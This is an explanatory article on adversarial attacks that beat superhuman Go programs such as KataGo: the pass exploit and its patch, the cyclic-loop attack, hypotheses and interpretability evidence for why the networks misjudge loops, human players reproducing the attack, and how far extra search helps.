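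The effect of search is even better evidence that the pass was a mistake. Under the same rules, the same network stops passing once it searches a little. If passing had been correct under those rules, a little search should not have changed the move.

KataGo passed because its network misjudged the result, and it stopped passing when search revealed the mistake. So the more charitable reading, that KataGo deserved congratulations for knowingly risking a loss on a technicality to play the way people want, is also wrong.

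In the best of the remaining objections, one participant in the discussion accepted all of this but questioned whether it mattered. The rules of KataGo's practice games could in principle have taught it about these positions, the participant argued, but they might be too rare for it to learn from. The participant compared KataGo to a tired driver on a road strewn with lifelike models of children and a few real ones. The driver might well hit a child, but it would make little sense to redesign driving lessons around that road. On this view, training KataGo against the trick would either use up part of its network on nonsense or make it slower to pass against ordinary opponents. The network is meant to guide a search, and the search fixes the problem.

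This criticism is fair as a judgment of KataGo's practical value. Few people run KataGo with so little search, and nobody playing under human rules would lose enough territory this way to lose the game. The critics were right that the pass attack did not reveal a misunderstanding of Go as people play it.

The authors have a much better case on the narrower question of whether KataGo lost. KataGo had the correct rules, made a losing move under them and misjudged the score by more than 200 points. Nobody had noticed in years of heavy use, which is unsurprising. People agree on which stones are dead, so they would rarely punish a pass like this, but an automatic search for weaknesses isn't limited by that custom.

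### The fix, and what it broke

To test whether passing caused the losses, Wang and colleagues added a hand-coded rule to KataGo. After the search finishes, the rule sets the probability of passing to zero unless KataGo has no legal moves or its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. KataGo already contained code that identifies pass-alive areas, using an algorithm that David Benson published in 1976.

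The rule forces KataGo to keep playing until its territory is safe under the strictest definition, so KataGo captures the scattered stones or encloses them in an area where the scoring removes them automatically. With this rule, and still without search, the 2022 network beat the adversary in all 1,600 test games. The adversary had therefore been winning only because KataGo passed early.

With the fix, KataGo plays on long after the winner is obvious, which is a drawback for human users. The average game against the adversary went from 95 moves to 421, about twice the length of a typical professional game. The fix also depends on someone knowing enough about Go to write the rule, and other tasks may have no simple algorithm for identifying when an action is safe.

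The patch also created a new weakness in seki positions, where whoever plays on the shared liberties first loses stones. Both players should leave such a position alone, which at the end of the game means passing. The patched KataGo usually can't pass then, because the shared points are not part of its own pass-alive territory.

Wang and colleagues give an example in which Black has almost finished a won game. The only unsettled part of the board is a seki in the bottom-left corner with two shared empty points. The ordinary 2022 network, playing Black with 128 visits, passes and wins by 8.5 points. The patched version, with the same number of visits, plays on one of the two points, which leaves its stones there with a single liberty. White takes that liberty, captures the stones and wins by 25.5 points, a swing of 34 points from one forced move. The extra search did not help here because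 the rule removes the pass after the search is over.

The researchers found this problem by attacking the patched program. They trained another adversary against it, starting from the weights of an early KataGo network instead of random ones. This adversary learned to set up such sekis repeatedly. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the unpatched one, so the patch had made this attack possible.

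According to FAR AI, the team built the patch partly to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the passing trick. Continued training against patched victims produced a much stronger adversary, which could beat KataGo even when KataGo searched deeply.

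## The cyclic attack and why KataGo misreads loops

With the patch in place, an adversary could no longer win by getting KataGo to pass too early. Wang and colleagues repeated their attack on the patched program and trained a new adversary that wins by capturing stones. It gives KataGo most of the board and gets it to build a large group that loops round and joins itself. Then it surrounds the loop and captures it. KataGo usually has an easy way to save the group, but it plays elsewhere until it is too late. The researchers didn't know about this weakness before they trained the adversary.

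### Training against the patched program

The adversary again searched with 600 visits per move and used the sampling variant. The main change was a much longer curriculum, which began with a very early KataGo network, no bigger than the adversary's own, and went through nine more before reaching the 2022 network. All of these victims had the patch and played without search. The researchers then let the 2022 network search, starting at two visits and rising in steps to 131,072. From then on, the adversary had to win more than three quarters of its games, instead of half, before moving on to the next victim.

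The researchers tested the fully trained adversary against the 2022 network with and without the patch:

| Version of the 2022 network | Victim's visits | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | 1 (no search) | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 1 (no search) | 1,000 | 100% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |

At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far above the estimated superhuman threshold. The adversary also won most of its games against much deeper searches. It did at least as well against the original network as against the patched one, so it wasn't exploiting a side effect of the patch. The researchers checked that it never won through the old passing trick.

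The full training run took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14% of the estimated compute used to train the 2022 network. Training the pass adversary had taken only about 20 GPU-days. The new adversary played about a million training games, less than 2% of KataGo's total, but many of them took a lot of compute because KataGo searched thousands of positions before each of its moves.

A shorter run would have done almost as well. After 750 GPU-days, or 4.7% of the compute used to train KataGo, the adversary won 64.6% of its games against the patched network with 4,096 visits. After 1,206 GPU-days, or 7.6%, it won 94%. The remaining thousand GPU-days raised its win rate by less than two percentage points.

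Whichever side wins, the margin tends to be large. FAR AI shows ten games against the patched network with 4,096 visits. The adversary won eight of them, by between 47.5 and 133.5 points, and lost the other two by 155.5 and 231.5. The adversary gives up so much of the board to set up its attack that it has almost nothing left if the attack fails.

### A typical game

Kellin Pelrine, the Go expert on the research team, analysed the adversary's play. In one annotated game, the patched 2022 network plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary plays White.

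The adversary plays unusual, inferior moves from the start. KataGo's estimate of its own winning chances passes 90% before move 10, and a strong human in Black's position would also have a large advantage.

At move 20 the adversary starts a manoeuvre that it repeats from game to game. It builds a small group in one quarter of the board, in a shape the analysis calls a "square 4", which players would normally judge dead. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines, near the edge, and leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this helps later because KataGo, already strong in the centre, tends not to answer the stones the adversary places there.

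From move 74 the adversary uses its "dead" stones. KataGo's stones form a connected loop around them in the top left, called a cyclic group. Over more than 100 moves, the adversary surrounds this group from the outside. The loop now has enemy stones on both sides, and the stones inside take up space where it might have made eyes. Unless the group can make two eyes, break out or capture some of the stones around it, it will die and the "dead" stones inside will live.

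At move 189, KataGo could still save the loop and win by a huge margin. Several straightforward moves would save it, and Pelrine thinks that even someone who had played for only a few months might find one. KataGo plays elsewhere, and after that it can't save the group or win the game, which continues for another 109 moves.

Pelrine also looked at ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, it had created a loop or a loop missing one stone. In four, it could have captured the loop at once or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. Some of these mistakes came from the sampling variant, which ignores the victim's search. The adversary's search predicted that KataGo would leave the loop undefended, so it did not prioritize the capture. In the other six games, KataGo broke through the surrounding stones or connected the loop to another group. KataGo may have detected the danger, but the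 moves also looked like ordinary ways to finish off a won game.

### From stones in atari to loops

The adversary didn't start out making loops. The researchers sampled games at regular intervals over its 545 million training steps to trace how its strategy developed.

Early on, the first and weakest victim was the only one the adversary beat often, and Pelrine found no consistent plan in the adversary's games. KataGo's early networks, playing without search, misjudged liberties in many different positions.

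By about 220 million steps, the adversary had a recognisable method and was regularly beating the 2022 network without search. It lured KataGo into building a large group with few liberties, then surrounded the group with kos and single stones in atari. KataGo's decisive mistake was often to connect two parts of its position by filling one of the group's last two liberties. The adversary then filled the other and captured the whole group. Only a minority of the groups it targeted were loops.

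This method almost never worked against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Until the moment of capture, KataGo could generally still save at least the main part of the group, so even a short search revealed the threat in time.

The method also worked less and less well against the first victim, although that network was much weaker than the others. Pelrine doubts that the network judged the positions any better. When far ahead, it simply played more defensive moves, including unnecessary captures of stones in atari. Some of these moves happened to save the large group. Human beginners often defend in the same way because they can't tell when a defence is necessary.

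After about 270 million training steps, most of the attacks used loops, but the adversary struggled against victims with search until nearly 500 million steps. Pelrine attributes this to the traps being too short. Successful attacks on the network with 4,096 visits seem to need at least three moves between the last chance to save the group and its capture. Towards the end of training, the adversary began setting longer traps and winning consistently.

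KataGo's network misjudges other kinds of large groups besides loops, but the loop is the kind that let the adversary hide the danger long enough to beat a search.

### Other programs and smaller boards

The researchers also tested the adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman open-source programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used 80,000. In these games the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so the predictions were often wrong.

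Thirteen wins is a small sample, but a player that loses to beginners shouldn't win any games at this level. In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a member of the team wrote that a human who won 3.5% of their games against the world's top player would have an Elo rating of about 3,245, enough to rank in the top 250. The team member added that the adversary's wins against both programs came from the cyclic attack.

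The other programs probably aren't much better at judging loops, despite the low win rates against them. In the same discussion, David Wu reported feeding test positions to Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independently trained program. All three badly misjudged loops, as KataGo did. The adversary seems to have trouble getting a different program to build the loop. An experienced Go player commenting on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, a post about the research, thought the adversary had memorised specific sequences for setting up the pattern. Those sequences depend on how KataGo tends to reply. A person can adjust the set-up to the opponent, and Pelrine later beat Leela Zero by hand.

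In comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a study of Leela Zero's network, Wu also suggested that programs that try to win by as many points as possible may be easier to trap than others, because they ignore more of their opponent's moves to take points elsewhere. That gives the attacker several moves in a row around the loop.

The adversary trained on boards from 7 by 7 to 19 by 19, but it set up loops and won games only on boards of at least 12 by 12. This is a limit of one adversary, which played only 11% of its training games on smaller boards. Tseng and colleagues later found a network that misjudged loops on a board as small as 11 by 11.

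### Certain of winning until the last moment

In games it loses to the adversary, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate then collapses, often one move before the adversary captures the loop. In some games the estimate swings wildly before it collapses. In one randomly selected game, it jumps suddenly between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight. The adversary's estimates for the same games are less confident and change much more slowly.

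This overconfidence helps explain why KataGo doesn't defend. If the network estimates a win probability above 99% for nearly every continuation, the search scores a move that saves the loop hardly higher than a move anywhere else. The search can find the difference only if it reaches positions near the capture, where the network's estimate drops.

So the important question is why the network thinks the loop is safe.

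### Counting liberties round a loop

Wu first points to convolution, comparing it to a game of telephone because information about a group has to travel along the group step by step. KataGo's global pooling reaches the whole board at once, but its averages and maxima don't show which liberties belong to which group.

A natural way to count a group's liberties under these conditions is for each stone to pass a running total to its neighbours. In Wu's example, a stone has one liberty to its north. The count arriving from its eastern neighbour is three, so it passes four on to the west. The count arriving from the west is one, so it passes two on to the east. In symbols, the message from stone $i$ to its neighbour $j$ is

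$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the number of liberties next to stone $i$, and the sum covers its other neighbours of the same colour. Leaving out $j$ stops a count from going straight back where it came from. Each stone gets the group's total by adding its own liberties to all the incoming messages. In the example, that makes five.

This works on a group with branches and ends, because every message eventually reaches an end and stops. A loop may have no end, so a message may keep circulating.

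Suppose 20 black stones form the outline of a 6 by 6 square and have eight liberties between them, each next to only one stone. After 20 steps, a message has travelled all the way round and collected all eight liberties. After 40 steps, it has collected them twice. One such message arrives from each direction, so every stone has a total of at least 32, although the group has only eight liberties. If White held one of the 20 points, the remaining black stones would form a chain with two ends, and the double counting would disappear.

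A correct method would have to track which stones and liberties it had already counted. Wu points out that programmers make the same mistake when they write a procedure for exploring a network of connections and forget to record where it has been. The procedure works if the network is a tree but fails if it contains a loop. Keeping that record would take up more of a neural network's capacity and be harder to learn.

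Ordinary Go gives the network little reason to learn to read large loops correctly. Small loops, such as the ring of stones around a one-point eye, are common, and the network needs only a few layers to recognise them. Wu estimates that large loops that aren't already safe for some other reason occur naturally in fewer than one game in a thousand. Among top professionals, a notable case turns up only every few years and usually makes the Go news. The faulty method would therefore give the right answer in more than 99.9% of games.

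Wu thought this account was more than 70% likely to be broadly right. That estimate applied to the general explanation, a combination of convolution and too few examples, and not to every detail of the counting.

One participant in the discussion doubted that the hypothesis could be the full explanation, since KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has inside liberties. Wu replied that this supported the hypothesis. KataGo handles inside liberties well when there is no large loop and consistently fails when there is one, so the loop must be what matters.

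Wu had also edited positions to test this. In one, a black group forms a connected loop around a white group. In two others, black stones surround a white group without forming a connected loop. KataGo misjudged positions with the loop but had no trouble with the others. Whether most of the liberties were outside or inside the loop made no consistent difference. These comparisons are good evidence that the loop causes the error, but weaker evidence for double counting, because any method of judging groups that fails on loops would produce the same pattern.

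### Eyes may matter more than liberties

Expert players care about how many moves the opponent would need to capture a group, and rarely about its literal number of liberties. If a group has two liberties but White must make a preparatory connection before filling one of them, capturing the group takes three moves. Wu expects a strong network to estimate something like this practical count, using many rules of thumb that work almost all the time. Leela Zero was already known to misjudge whether some very large groups were in atari, which suggests it had never learned an exact method.

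In the comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu therefore recommended studying eyes first. If the network passes partial counts of eyes along a group, it could count one possible eye twice as the count travels round the loop. This would be much more serious than double counting liberties. A group with many liberties can still be dead if it has no eyes and strong enemy groups surround it, but a group with two eyes is alive whatever surrounds it, and this held in practically every training game. An extra eye would make the network treat the loop as permanently safe.

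This version better fits the collapse in KataGo's confidence. KataGo's inputs mark every group with one, two or three liberties, so the network doesn't need to count them once a loop is that close to capture. If it were only miscounting liberties, its confidence should start to fall at that stage, but it often stays high until one move before the capture. The error could last much longer if the network wrongly treats the group as having two eyes, because two eyes keep a group alive even when it has no other liberties.

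That argument is only suggestive, since nobody has shown how the network combines the liberty inputs with its other calculations. But Wu's experiments with several programs pointed to the same error in judging eyes. Leela Zero, which receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is, misjudges loops too, so the weakness can't come from KataGo's hand-written inputs alone.

Tseng and colleagues describe Wu's proposal more generally, saying that convolution leads the network to learn a local rule for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this rule doesn't carry over to larger groups. This covers both liberties and eyes. It would also explain the attacks from the middle of the adversary's training, which double counting round a loop can't explain because most of the large groups captured then weren't loops.

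### Changing a single stone

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of the error inside the network. They needed pairs of nearly identical positions, one with a complete loop and one without.

One pair of positions came from a game that a member of the team played against KataGo. Changing the colour of a single stone breaks the loop. This alters the score by at most one point and doesn't change the best next moves, the number of liberties or the fate of any group. The loop is doomed in both positions, but many versions of KataGo's network evaluate them very differently.

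The same thing happened in a simple position that the researchers built by hand. They broke the loop by swapping the colours of two neighbouring stones, and here the change didn't affect the score at all. These tests used the network without search, so they show that the error is already present in its first judgment of a position.

The researchers then compared the network's activations, the numbers that each layer calculates and passes on, with the loop intact and with it broken. At layer 26 of about 40, most of the 256 channels (grids of numbers) changed little. Two or three changed across the entire board, most clearly the ones they labelled M4 and K15. Earlier layers had no comparable change.

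The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair and, less strongly, in a third pair, where the loop was alive and KataGo was winning. The researchers suggest the difference was smaller there because the group really was safe, with or without the loop. As a check, they took a position in which the loop was already broken and moved a stone without affecting the loop. M4 and K15 showed nothing unusual this time, so they don't simply react to any small change on the board.

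A second comparison ran the same position through nine versions of the network: the 2022 network, four earlier versions and four later ones. The last two had trained partly on positions from cyclic attacks, after KataGo's developers began to respond to the problem. All nine behaved similarly up to about layer 11. The most recent version then diverged from the 2022 network, gradually at first and sharply from around layer 21. At layer 26, much of the difference was in M4 and K15, the same channels that changed when a loop was broken.

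The evidence doesn't establish that these channels contain the faulty count. The differences between versions begin several layers earlier, so M4 and K15 may only pass on a mistake made elsewhere. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the channels may not be the root cause. The study also used only a handful of positions. Wu's hypothesis predicts that a total of liberties or eyes grows as it goes round the loop, but nothing in the study shows this.

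A more direct test would be to alter the channels while the network evaluates a loop and see whether its judgment improves. The study of Leela Zero used this kind of intervention on ladders and found one channel, very early in the network, that was overwhelmingly important for judging whether a ladder works. The study didn't cover the cyclic attack. Wu thought eyes would be easier to investigate than liberties, because a network only needs to count eyes up to two.

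Understanding KataGo's error might not explain the weakness in general. Wu's explanation depends on convolution, but Tseng and colleagues later trained a network without it that was also vulnerable to the cyclic attack. The scarcity of loops in self-play is still a plausible part of the explanation, since it would affect any network trained on such games.

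## People win by hand, and beginners beat the adversary, 2023

A person can play the cyclic attack without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, learned it by analysing the adversary's games and used it to beat several programs that no human could normally beat. However, people new to Go could beat the adversary.

### A strong amateur

The wins became widely known in February 2023 through a Financial Times report. The American Go E-Journal, in *Man beats machine in human victory over AI* (2023), reprinted the opening of the report, which described Pelrine as an American player one level below the top amateur ranking who had "comprehensively defeated" a leading program.

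Many headlines correctly called Pelrine an amateur, but he is a strong player. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* interprets his entry in the American Go Association's database as 6 dan and compares this to an international master in chess. Pelrine teaches Go and has twice represented the United States at international events, including the World Mind Sports Games. Still, a 6 dan amateur playing ordinary Go has practically no chance against a program that beats the best professionals.

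The news reports were less clear about how much help he had. Vice's *A human amateur beat a top Go-playing AI using a simple trick* said he used suggestions from another computer program, which could be taken to mean advice during the games. According to FAR AI, he studied the adversary's game records beforehand and had no other help from an algorithm. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* also reported that he won without further computer help.

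### The games

Pelrine's best-known result is 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005, a custom version of KataGo that someone outside the research team ran on the KGS server. It ranked 9 dan, the top of the KGS scale, and was the strongest program available there at the time. Pelrine played under the server's normal conditions for humans. Even in the game he lost, his attack captured the loop, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

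Fifteen games give only a rough estimate of the win rate. At 95% confidence, the true rate could be as low as about 68%. But without the attack, Pelrine would have expected to lose nearly every game, so there is little doubt that the method works.

He also gave JBXKata005 handicaps of three, five and nine stones, and won in every case. Wang and colleagues write that a professional who received nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or computer.

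Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when they searched far more, using 100,000 visits per move, nearly 800 times the higher estimate of where superhuman play begins. The KataGo network in that game was newer than the one the adversary had trained against. David Wu had prepared it for a tournament, and FAR AI expected it to be at least as strong as the 2022 network.

These two games don't establish a win rate at 100,000 visits. Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits. That is a far higher share than the adversary won, although Leela Zero was allowed to search much more in the adversary's games.

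Unlike the adversary, Pelrine didn't need the network's outputs or many games against each program. Wang and colleagues point out that someone could therefore learn an attack on an open-source program and use it against one whose network is secret.

### How to play the attack

Wang and colleagues divide the human version into three steps: set up an inner group that the program surrounds with a loop, surround the loop, and guarantee its capture before the program detects the danger. The attacker must also keep enough territory elsewhere. Pelrine's game as White against KataGo at 100,000 visits is an example.

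He began with a small group towards the top right, which was in place by move 36. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* recommends giving such a group just enough room to live inside the opponent's territory. The loop around a living group can't escape by capturing it. Dead stones can also serve as the inner group, as they did in many of the adversary's games, but then they and the loop are in a race to capture each other.

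Next, KataGo had to build a loop around the inner group. An attacker can't simply force this, but can make the necessary moves attractive. By move 95, Pelrine had created a position in which KataGo's best move was to complete the loop, so it could play well and still end up with the kind of group it misjudges.

While KataGo surrounded the inner group, Pelrine was building a second ring outside the loop. According to the recipe, this outer ring can be quite loose, and its stones don't need to make eyes. They only have to stop the loop from breaking out to the rest of the board. Pelrine had surrounded the loop by move 122.

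This stage can involve some risk. In the game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, Pelrine skipped a safe connecting move after move 95 and tried to surround the loop immediately. He succeeded, but at move 156 Leela Zero could still have saved its stones by capturing one of the groups around them. It did not do so in time, lost the loop and resigned at move 199.

Once the outer ring is closed, the attacker starts to fill the loop's liberties. According to the recipe, an accurate count of the race may make the attacker's position look hopeless, but the attacker should continue anyway. A strong human would now defend, and the attack would often fail. The program often makes small, slack moves elsewhere instead, as Go programs tend to do when they are far ahead. The attacker has to answer the moves that contain real threats but can ignore many of the others.

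Against KataGo, the final stage lasted until move 210. By then Black could no longer save any of its stones in the top right, and KataGo resigned. In one of the KGS games, JBXKata005 could no longer save its loop at move 189, although the loop still had several liberties. It played on until Pelrine captured the loop, then resigned at move 237.

The last requirement is easy to overlook, and Pelrine's one loss to JBXKata005 came from neglecting it. Under area scoring, every point that changes hands shifts the margin by two. If the program would win by 70 points with its loop intact, the attacker has to take at least 36 points from it, including the points under the captured stones. Capturing the loop won't be enough if it is too small or if the attacker has given away too much of the board while preparing the trap.

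A nine-stone handicap makes the attack harder. In the annotated game, JBXKata005 had stones across the whole board before Pelrine's first move, so his inner group started inside enemy territory. By move 141 he had closed a ring with numerous defects around the loop. The program could easily have made two eyes inside the ring or captured some of the key stones around it. It did neither and resigned at move 227, so the attack can work even when it is played imprecisely.

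### Who can learn it

Pelrine told the Financial Times that the method was "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn, Mezha.Media reported. *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* says that readers probably can't do it themselves, but that the recipe seems reliable for people with good basic Go skills.

The attack is easier to understand than to carry out. *How to Beat Superhuman AIs*, a MetaFilter post, discusses a demonstration by Nick Sibicky, another strong amateur, and suggests that anyone with a basic understanding of Go should be able to follow the technique. But using it in a game takes ordinary Go skill, because the player must keep a large group from escaping, notice which threats are real and estimate the score.

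There is some evidence that weaker players can do it too. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a thread that RobertJasiek started on the Go forum Life in 19x19, one participant mentioned a 5 kyu player on another server who had reported succeeding two months earlier. That player would be about ten ranks below Pelrine. This is a second-hand account of a single win, and it doesn't include how much the program was searching. The evidence that people can win consistently comes mainly from Pelrine's games.

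The attack became harder for people after KataGo's developers responded. Pelrine beat a retrained version in March 2024, but it was playing without search, and FAR AI calls the method he used difficult for humans to learn.

### Games won and positions misjudged

At least one person already knew about part of the flaw, though the American Go E-Journal's extract called it "previously unknown". In the forum thread, Wu said he had tested loops in other programs in about 2020 or 2021, when the problem first came to light. But Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their adversary did.

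RobertJasiek asked how Wu could know what the programs were getting wrong when nobody fully understood what happens inside their networks. Wu agreed that his explanation wasn't proven, but he had more evidence than a wrong estimate of the winning chances. Whenever he edited a position, he could also see which groups KataGo's ownership output predicted would survive.

Tests like these show that a program misjudges a position, but to win, a player also has to get the program into that position during a game. The program might happen to choose moves that avoid loops, or the attacker might capture a loop and still have too few points to win. A won game is therefore much stronger evidence of a practical weakness than a misjudged position.

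Wang and colleagues report that players outside the team have also beaten KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai by using the attack by hand. FineArt is a strong Chinese program, and Sai is an open-source relative of Leela Zero.

In the discussion of *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a member of the team also pointed to a video on the Chinese site Bilibili that includes positions with loops that KataGo, FineArt and another strong Chinese program, Golaxy, all misjudge. The person who posted it appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo by hand in nine-stone handicap games, so Pelrine was probably not the only one to do this.

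The evidence for each program is as follows:

| Program | Have people won with the cyclic attack? | Does it misjudge loops in test positions? |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo | Yes | Yes |
| Leela Zero | Yes | Yes |
| ELF OpenGo | Yes | Yes |
| FineArt | Yes | Yes |
| Sai | Yes | No test reported |
| Golaxy | No win reported | Yes |
| MiniGo | No win reported | Yes |

When the team member wrote about the video, FineArt, like Golaxy, had misjudged diagrams but had no known losses. The team member warned that this didn't necessarily mean anyone could carry out the attack from an empty board. Later wins showed that people could do this against FineArt. Golaxy may well be vulnerable too, but misjudged positions alone don't prove it.

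The list of outside wins includes the programs' names but not how many games people played or how much the programs searched, so it shows that the attack can work against each program but not how often.

### Beginners beat the adversary

Tony Wang, the novice who had beaten the pass adversary by more than 250 points, also played two games against the fully trained cyclic adversary. He won by 36.5 points as Black and 65.5 as White. These margins were much smaller but still comfortable by normal standards.

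Wang had helped build the adversary, so he might have won partly because he knew what it would try. A public test provided better evidence. The researchers put the cyclic adversary on KGS as Adversary0 and let anyone play it for a month. It played more than 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu.

That is the level of a novice who has finished the first few lessons. A complete beginner would probably still lose to the adversary, but many casual players would beat it easily. JBXKata005, a version of the program the adversary was trained to beat, ranked 25 levels higher on the same server.

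The rank may even slightly overstate Adversary0's strength. Wang and colleagues report that other programs also played it on KGS, and that these games confirmed that it could use the cyclic attack. If wins against strong programs counted towards its rank, they would have raised it.

The researchers acknowledge that the adversary had no model of how people play, which is a significant flaw in these tests. Its search modeled human opponents as the 2022 KataGo network playing without search, so it often planned for replies that a person would never make. It might have played better with more accurate predictions.

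Wang and colleagues doubt that an accurate model of its human opponent would have won the adversary many more games. The adversary does poorly even against some other versions of KataGo, so they expect its tricks to fail against people as well. They had no such model to test this conjecture, but it is reasonable. Even if better predictions helped the adversary decide when to attack, they couldn't make a person abandon a group that is obviously in danger.

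The flaw hardly affects the comparison with KataGo. The adversary that lost to Wang used the same network, the same 600 visits and the same assumption about its opponent as it did when it beat KataGo at superhuman settings.

The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats Wang, and Wang beats the adversary, so the three players form a loop. KataGo's win over Wang is assumed, because Wang is a Go novice. Pelrine could not take Wang's place in the loop, because he can beat KataGo himself.

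## How far more search helps

Wang and colleagues found that searching further makes KataGo harder to beat with the cyclic attack, but the adversary still wins most games when KataGo examines ten million positions before every move. KataGo needs only 32 visits per move to stop the pass attack. Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to find the best move in any position, but only in the limit of infinite search, as Adam Gleave, a co-author of the attack, pointed out in the discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*.

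### Up to ten million visits

The researchers played the fully trained adversary, with its usual 600 visits, against the original 2022 network at three levels of search:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

With only fifty games, the 95% confidence interval for the win rate at ten million visits runs from about 58% to 84%. The gap between the last two rows could easily be due to chance, but the drop from 97.3% is too large for chance to explain.

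When KataGo does lose at ten million visits, it still loses heavily. FAR AI shows eight games played at that search level. The adversary won six of them, by 89.5 to 167.5 points, and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points.

In 2022, ten million visits took more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. These games often last around 350 moves, half of them KataGo's, so a single game would take more than a week. Newer hardware is faster. The Online Go forum post *KataGo speeds of different hardwares* reports about 6,500 visits per second on an Nvidia RTX 4070 graphics card with a newer KataGo network. At that speed, ten million visits take about 26 minutes, which is still far too slow for normal play. ELF OpenGo won its 20 games against professionals with 80,000 visits, less than a hundredth as many.

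To finish the games in a reasonable time, the researchers split KataGo's search into parallel threads, using 10 for searches of one million visits and 1,024 for ten million. For a fixed number of visits, more threads tend to make a program weaker, so KataGo might have done somewhat better with fewer threads.

### Other reasons for the lower win rate

The adversary may win less often because KataGo judges loops better when it searches more. Wang and colleagues name three other possible reasons:

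- The adversary's search assumes that KataGo plays without search, so its predictions get worse as KataGo searches more.
- The adversary trained against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits, and may be less prepared for how it plays beyond that.
- More search might make KataGo less inclined to build loops at all. The researchers compare this to a person who hates mushrooms and so rarely eats a poisonous one, however bad they are at recognising them.

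The false assumption about KataGo hurts the adversary's results. In tests with an older version of the adversary, the sampling variant won less often as KataGo searched more. The recursive variant, which simulates KataGo's whole search, won every game.

Simulating a million visits at every step would take far too much computation, but a rough simulation helps. Pelrine examined 50 games in which KataGo used a million visits. The adversary lost nine of them. In five of those losses, it had surrounded a loop and reached a winning position, then made a mistake that let KataGo break out. The researchers returned to the last winning position in each of these games and ran the recursive variant with different amounts of simulated search. The adversary found a correct move in two of the five positions with 10 simulated visits, three with 100, four with 10,000, and all five with 100,000.

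If the adversary had gone on to win those five games, its win rate would have been 92% instead of 82%. Much of the decline may therefore come from the adversary not expecting a defence, which an attacker could correct. Simulating 100 visits would add about 60,000 visits to each of the adversary's moves, which is few compared with KataGo's million.

### Finding the move that saves the loop

To test KataGo's judgment more directly, the researchers took the adversary out of the experiment. Pelrine picked the last position from which KataGo could still have won in each of ten games it had lost. KataGo had played those games with 1,600 visits per move against an older version of the adversary, whose curriculum had stopped at 256 visits.

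Pelrine chose positions with fairly clear right and wrong moves, because in many others KataGo can postpone the decision by making a threat that needs an answer but changes nothing. The researchers then gave KataGo more search and checked whether its top-ranked move would win. They later repeated the test on six positions where the loop could be captured three moves after KataGo's decisive mistake.

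| KataGo's visits | Solved, of the ten positions | Solved, of the six three-move traps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The loops were already on the board and the adversary made no moves, so none of the three alternative explanations applies. More search does help KataGo detect the danger. Searching 500,000 visits is practical, since it takes about 77 seconds at the speed in the forum post.

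The improvement isn't perfectly steady. In one of the ten positions, KataGo found the right move at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive one at 100,000, and returned to a right one at 250,000. The last of the three-move traps still worked against KataGo at a million visits, but not at 2.5 million.

In a harder test, the researchers took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits per move. Each position was again KataGo's last chance to win, and this time they gave it a billion visits. It chose a losing move in all five. At 6,500 visits per second, a billion visits would take nearly two days for a single move. Wang and colleagues conclude that search alone is unlikely to solve the problem without revolutionary progress in hardware.

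The test shows that the adversary can create positions in which even a billion visits are not enough. It doesn't measure how often KataGo would lose with that much search, because the five positions were selected from those where a million visits had already failed, and a program that used a billion visits throughout the game might have avoided some of them.

### Why the search misses the capture

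The search averages the network's estimates, so adding thousands more estimates doesn't help if the network rates the loop as safe in nearly every position. To detect the threat, the search has to reach positions close to the capture, but it is unlikely to get there. The same network guides the opponent's moves in the tree, and it usually gives little probability to attacking a loop it rates as safe.

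A simplified calculation shows why a slightly longer trap can be much harder to find. Suppose that each move in the critical line receives a share $f$ of the visits to the position before it, and that the line is $d$ moves long. The number of visits needed before one of them reaches the end is roughly

$$N \approx \frac{1}{f^{\,d}}$$

If $f$ is one fifth, a line of six moves needs about 16,000 visits and a line of eight needs about 390,000. Real searches divide their visits less evenly and give more of them to a line once it starts to look good for the attacker, but each additional move still multiplies the number of visits needed.

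Even after the search has found the capture, it may take a while to switch to another move. Suppose KataGo's top move has had 10,000 visits with an average value of 0.99. If the next 100 visits all end in a lost position valued at zero, the average only falls to 0.98. That may be enough to make the search try a different move. But if the new move also does nothing about the loop, the search has to find the capture again in that branch, and there may be dozens of such moves.

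Researchers knew about these problems long before the attack on KataGo. In *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods*, Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman (2012) studied an older form of tree search without a trained network. They hid simple winning strategies in artificial game trees and found that search time grew exponentially with the depth of the critical moves. They also found that averaging made early misjudgments slow to correct.

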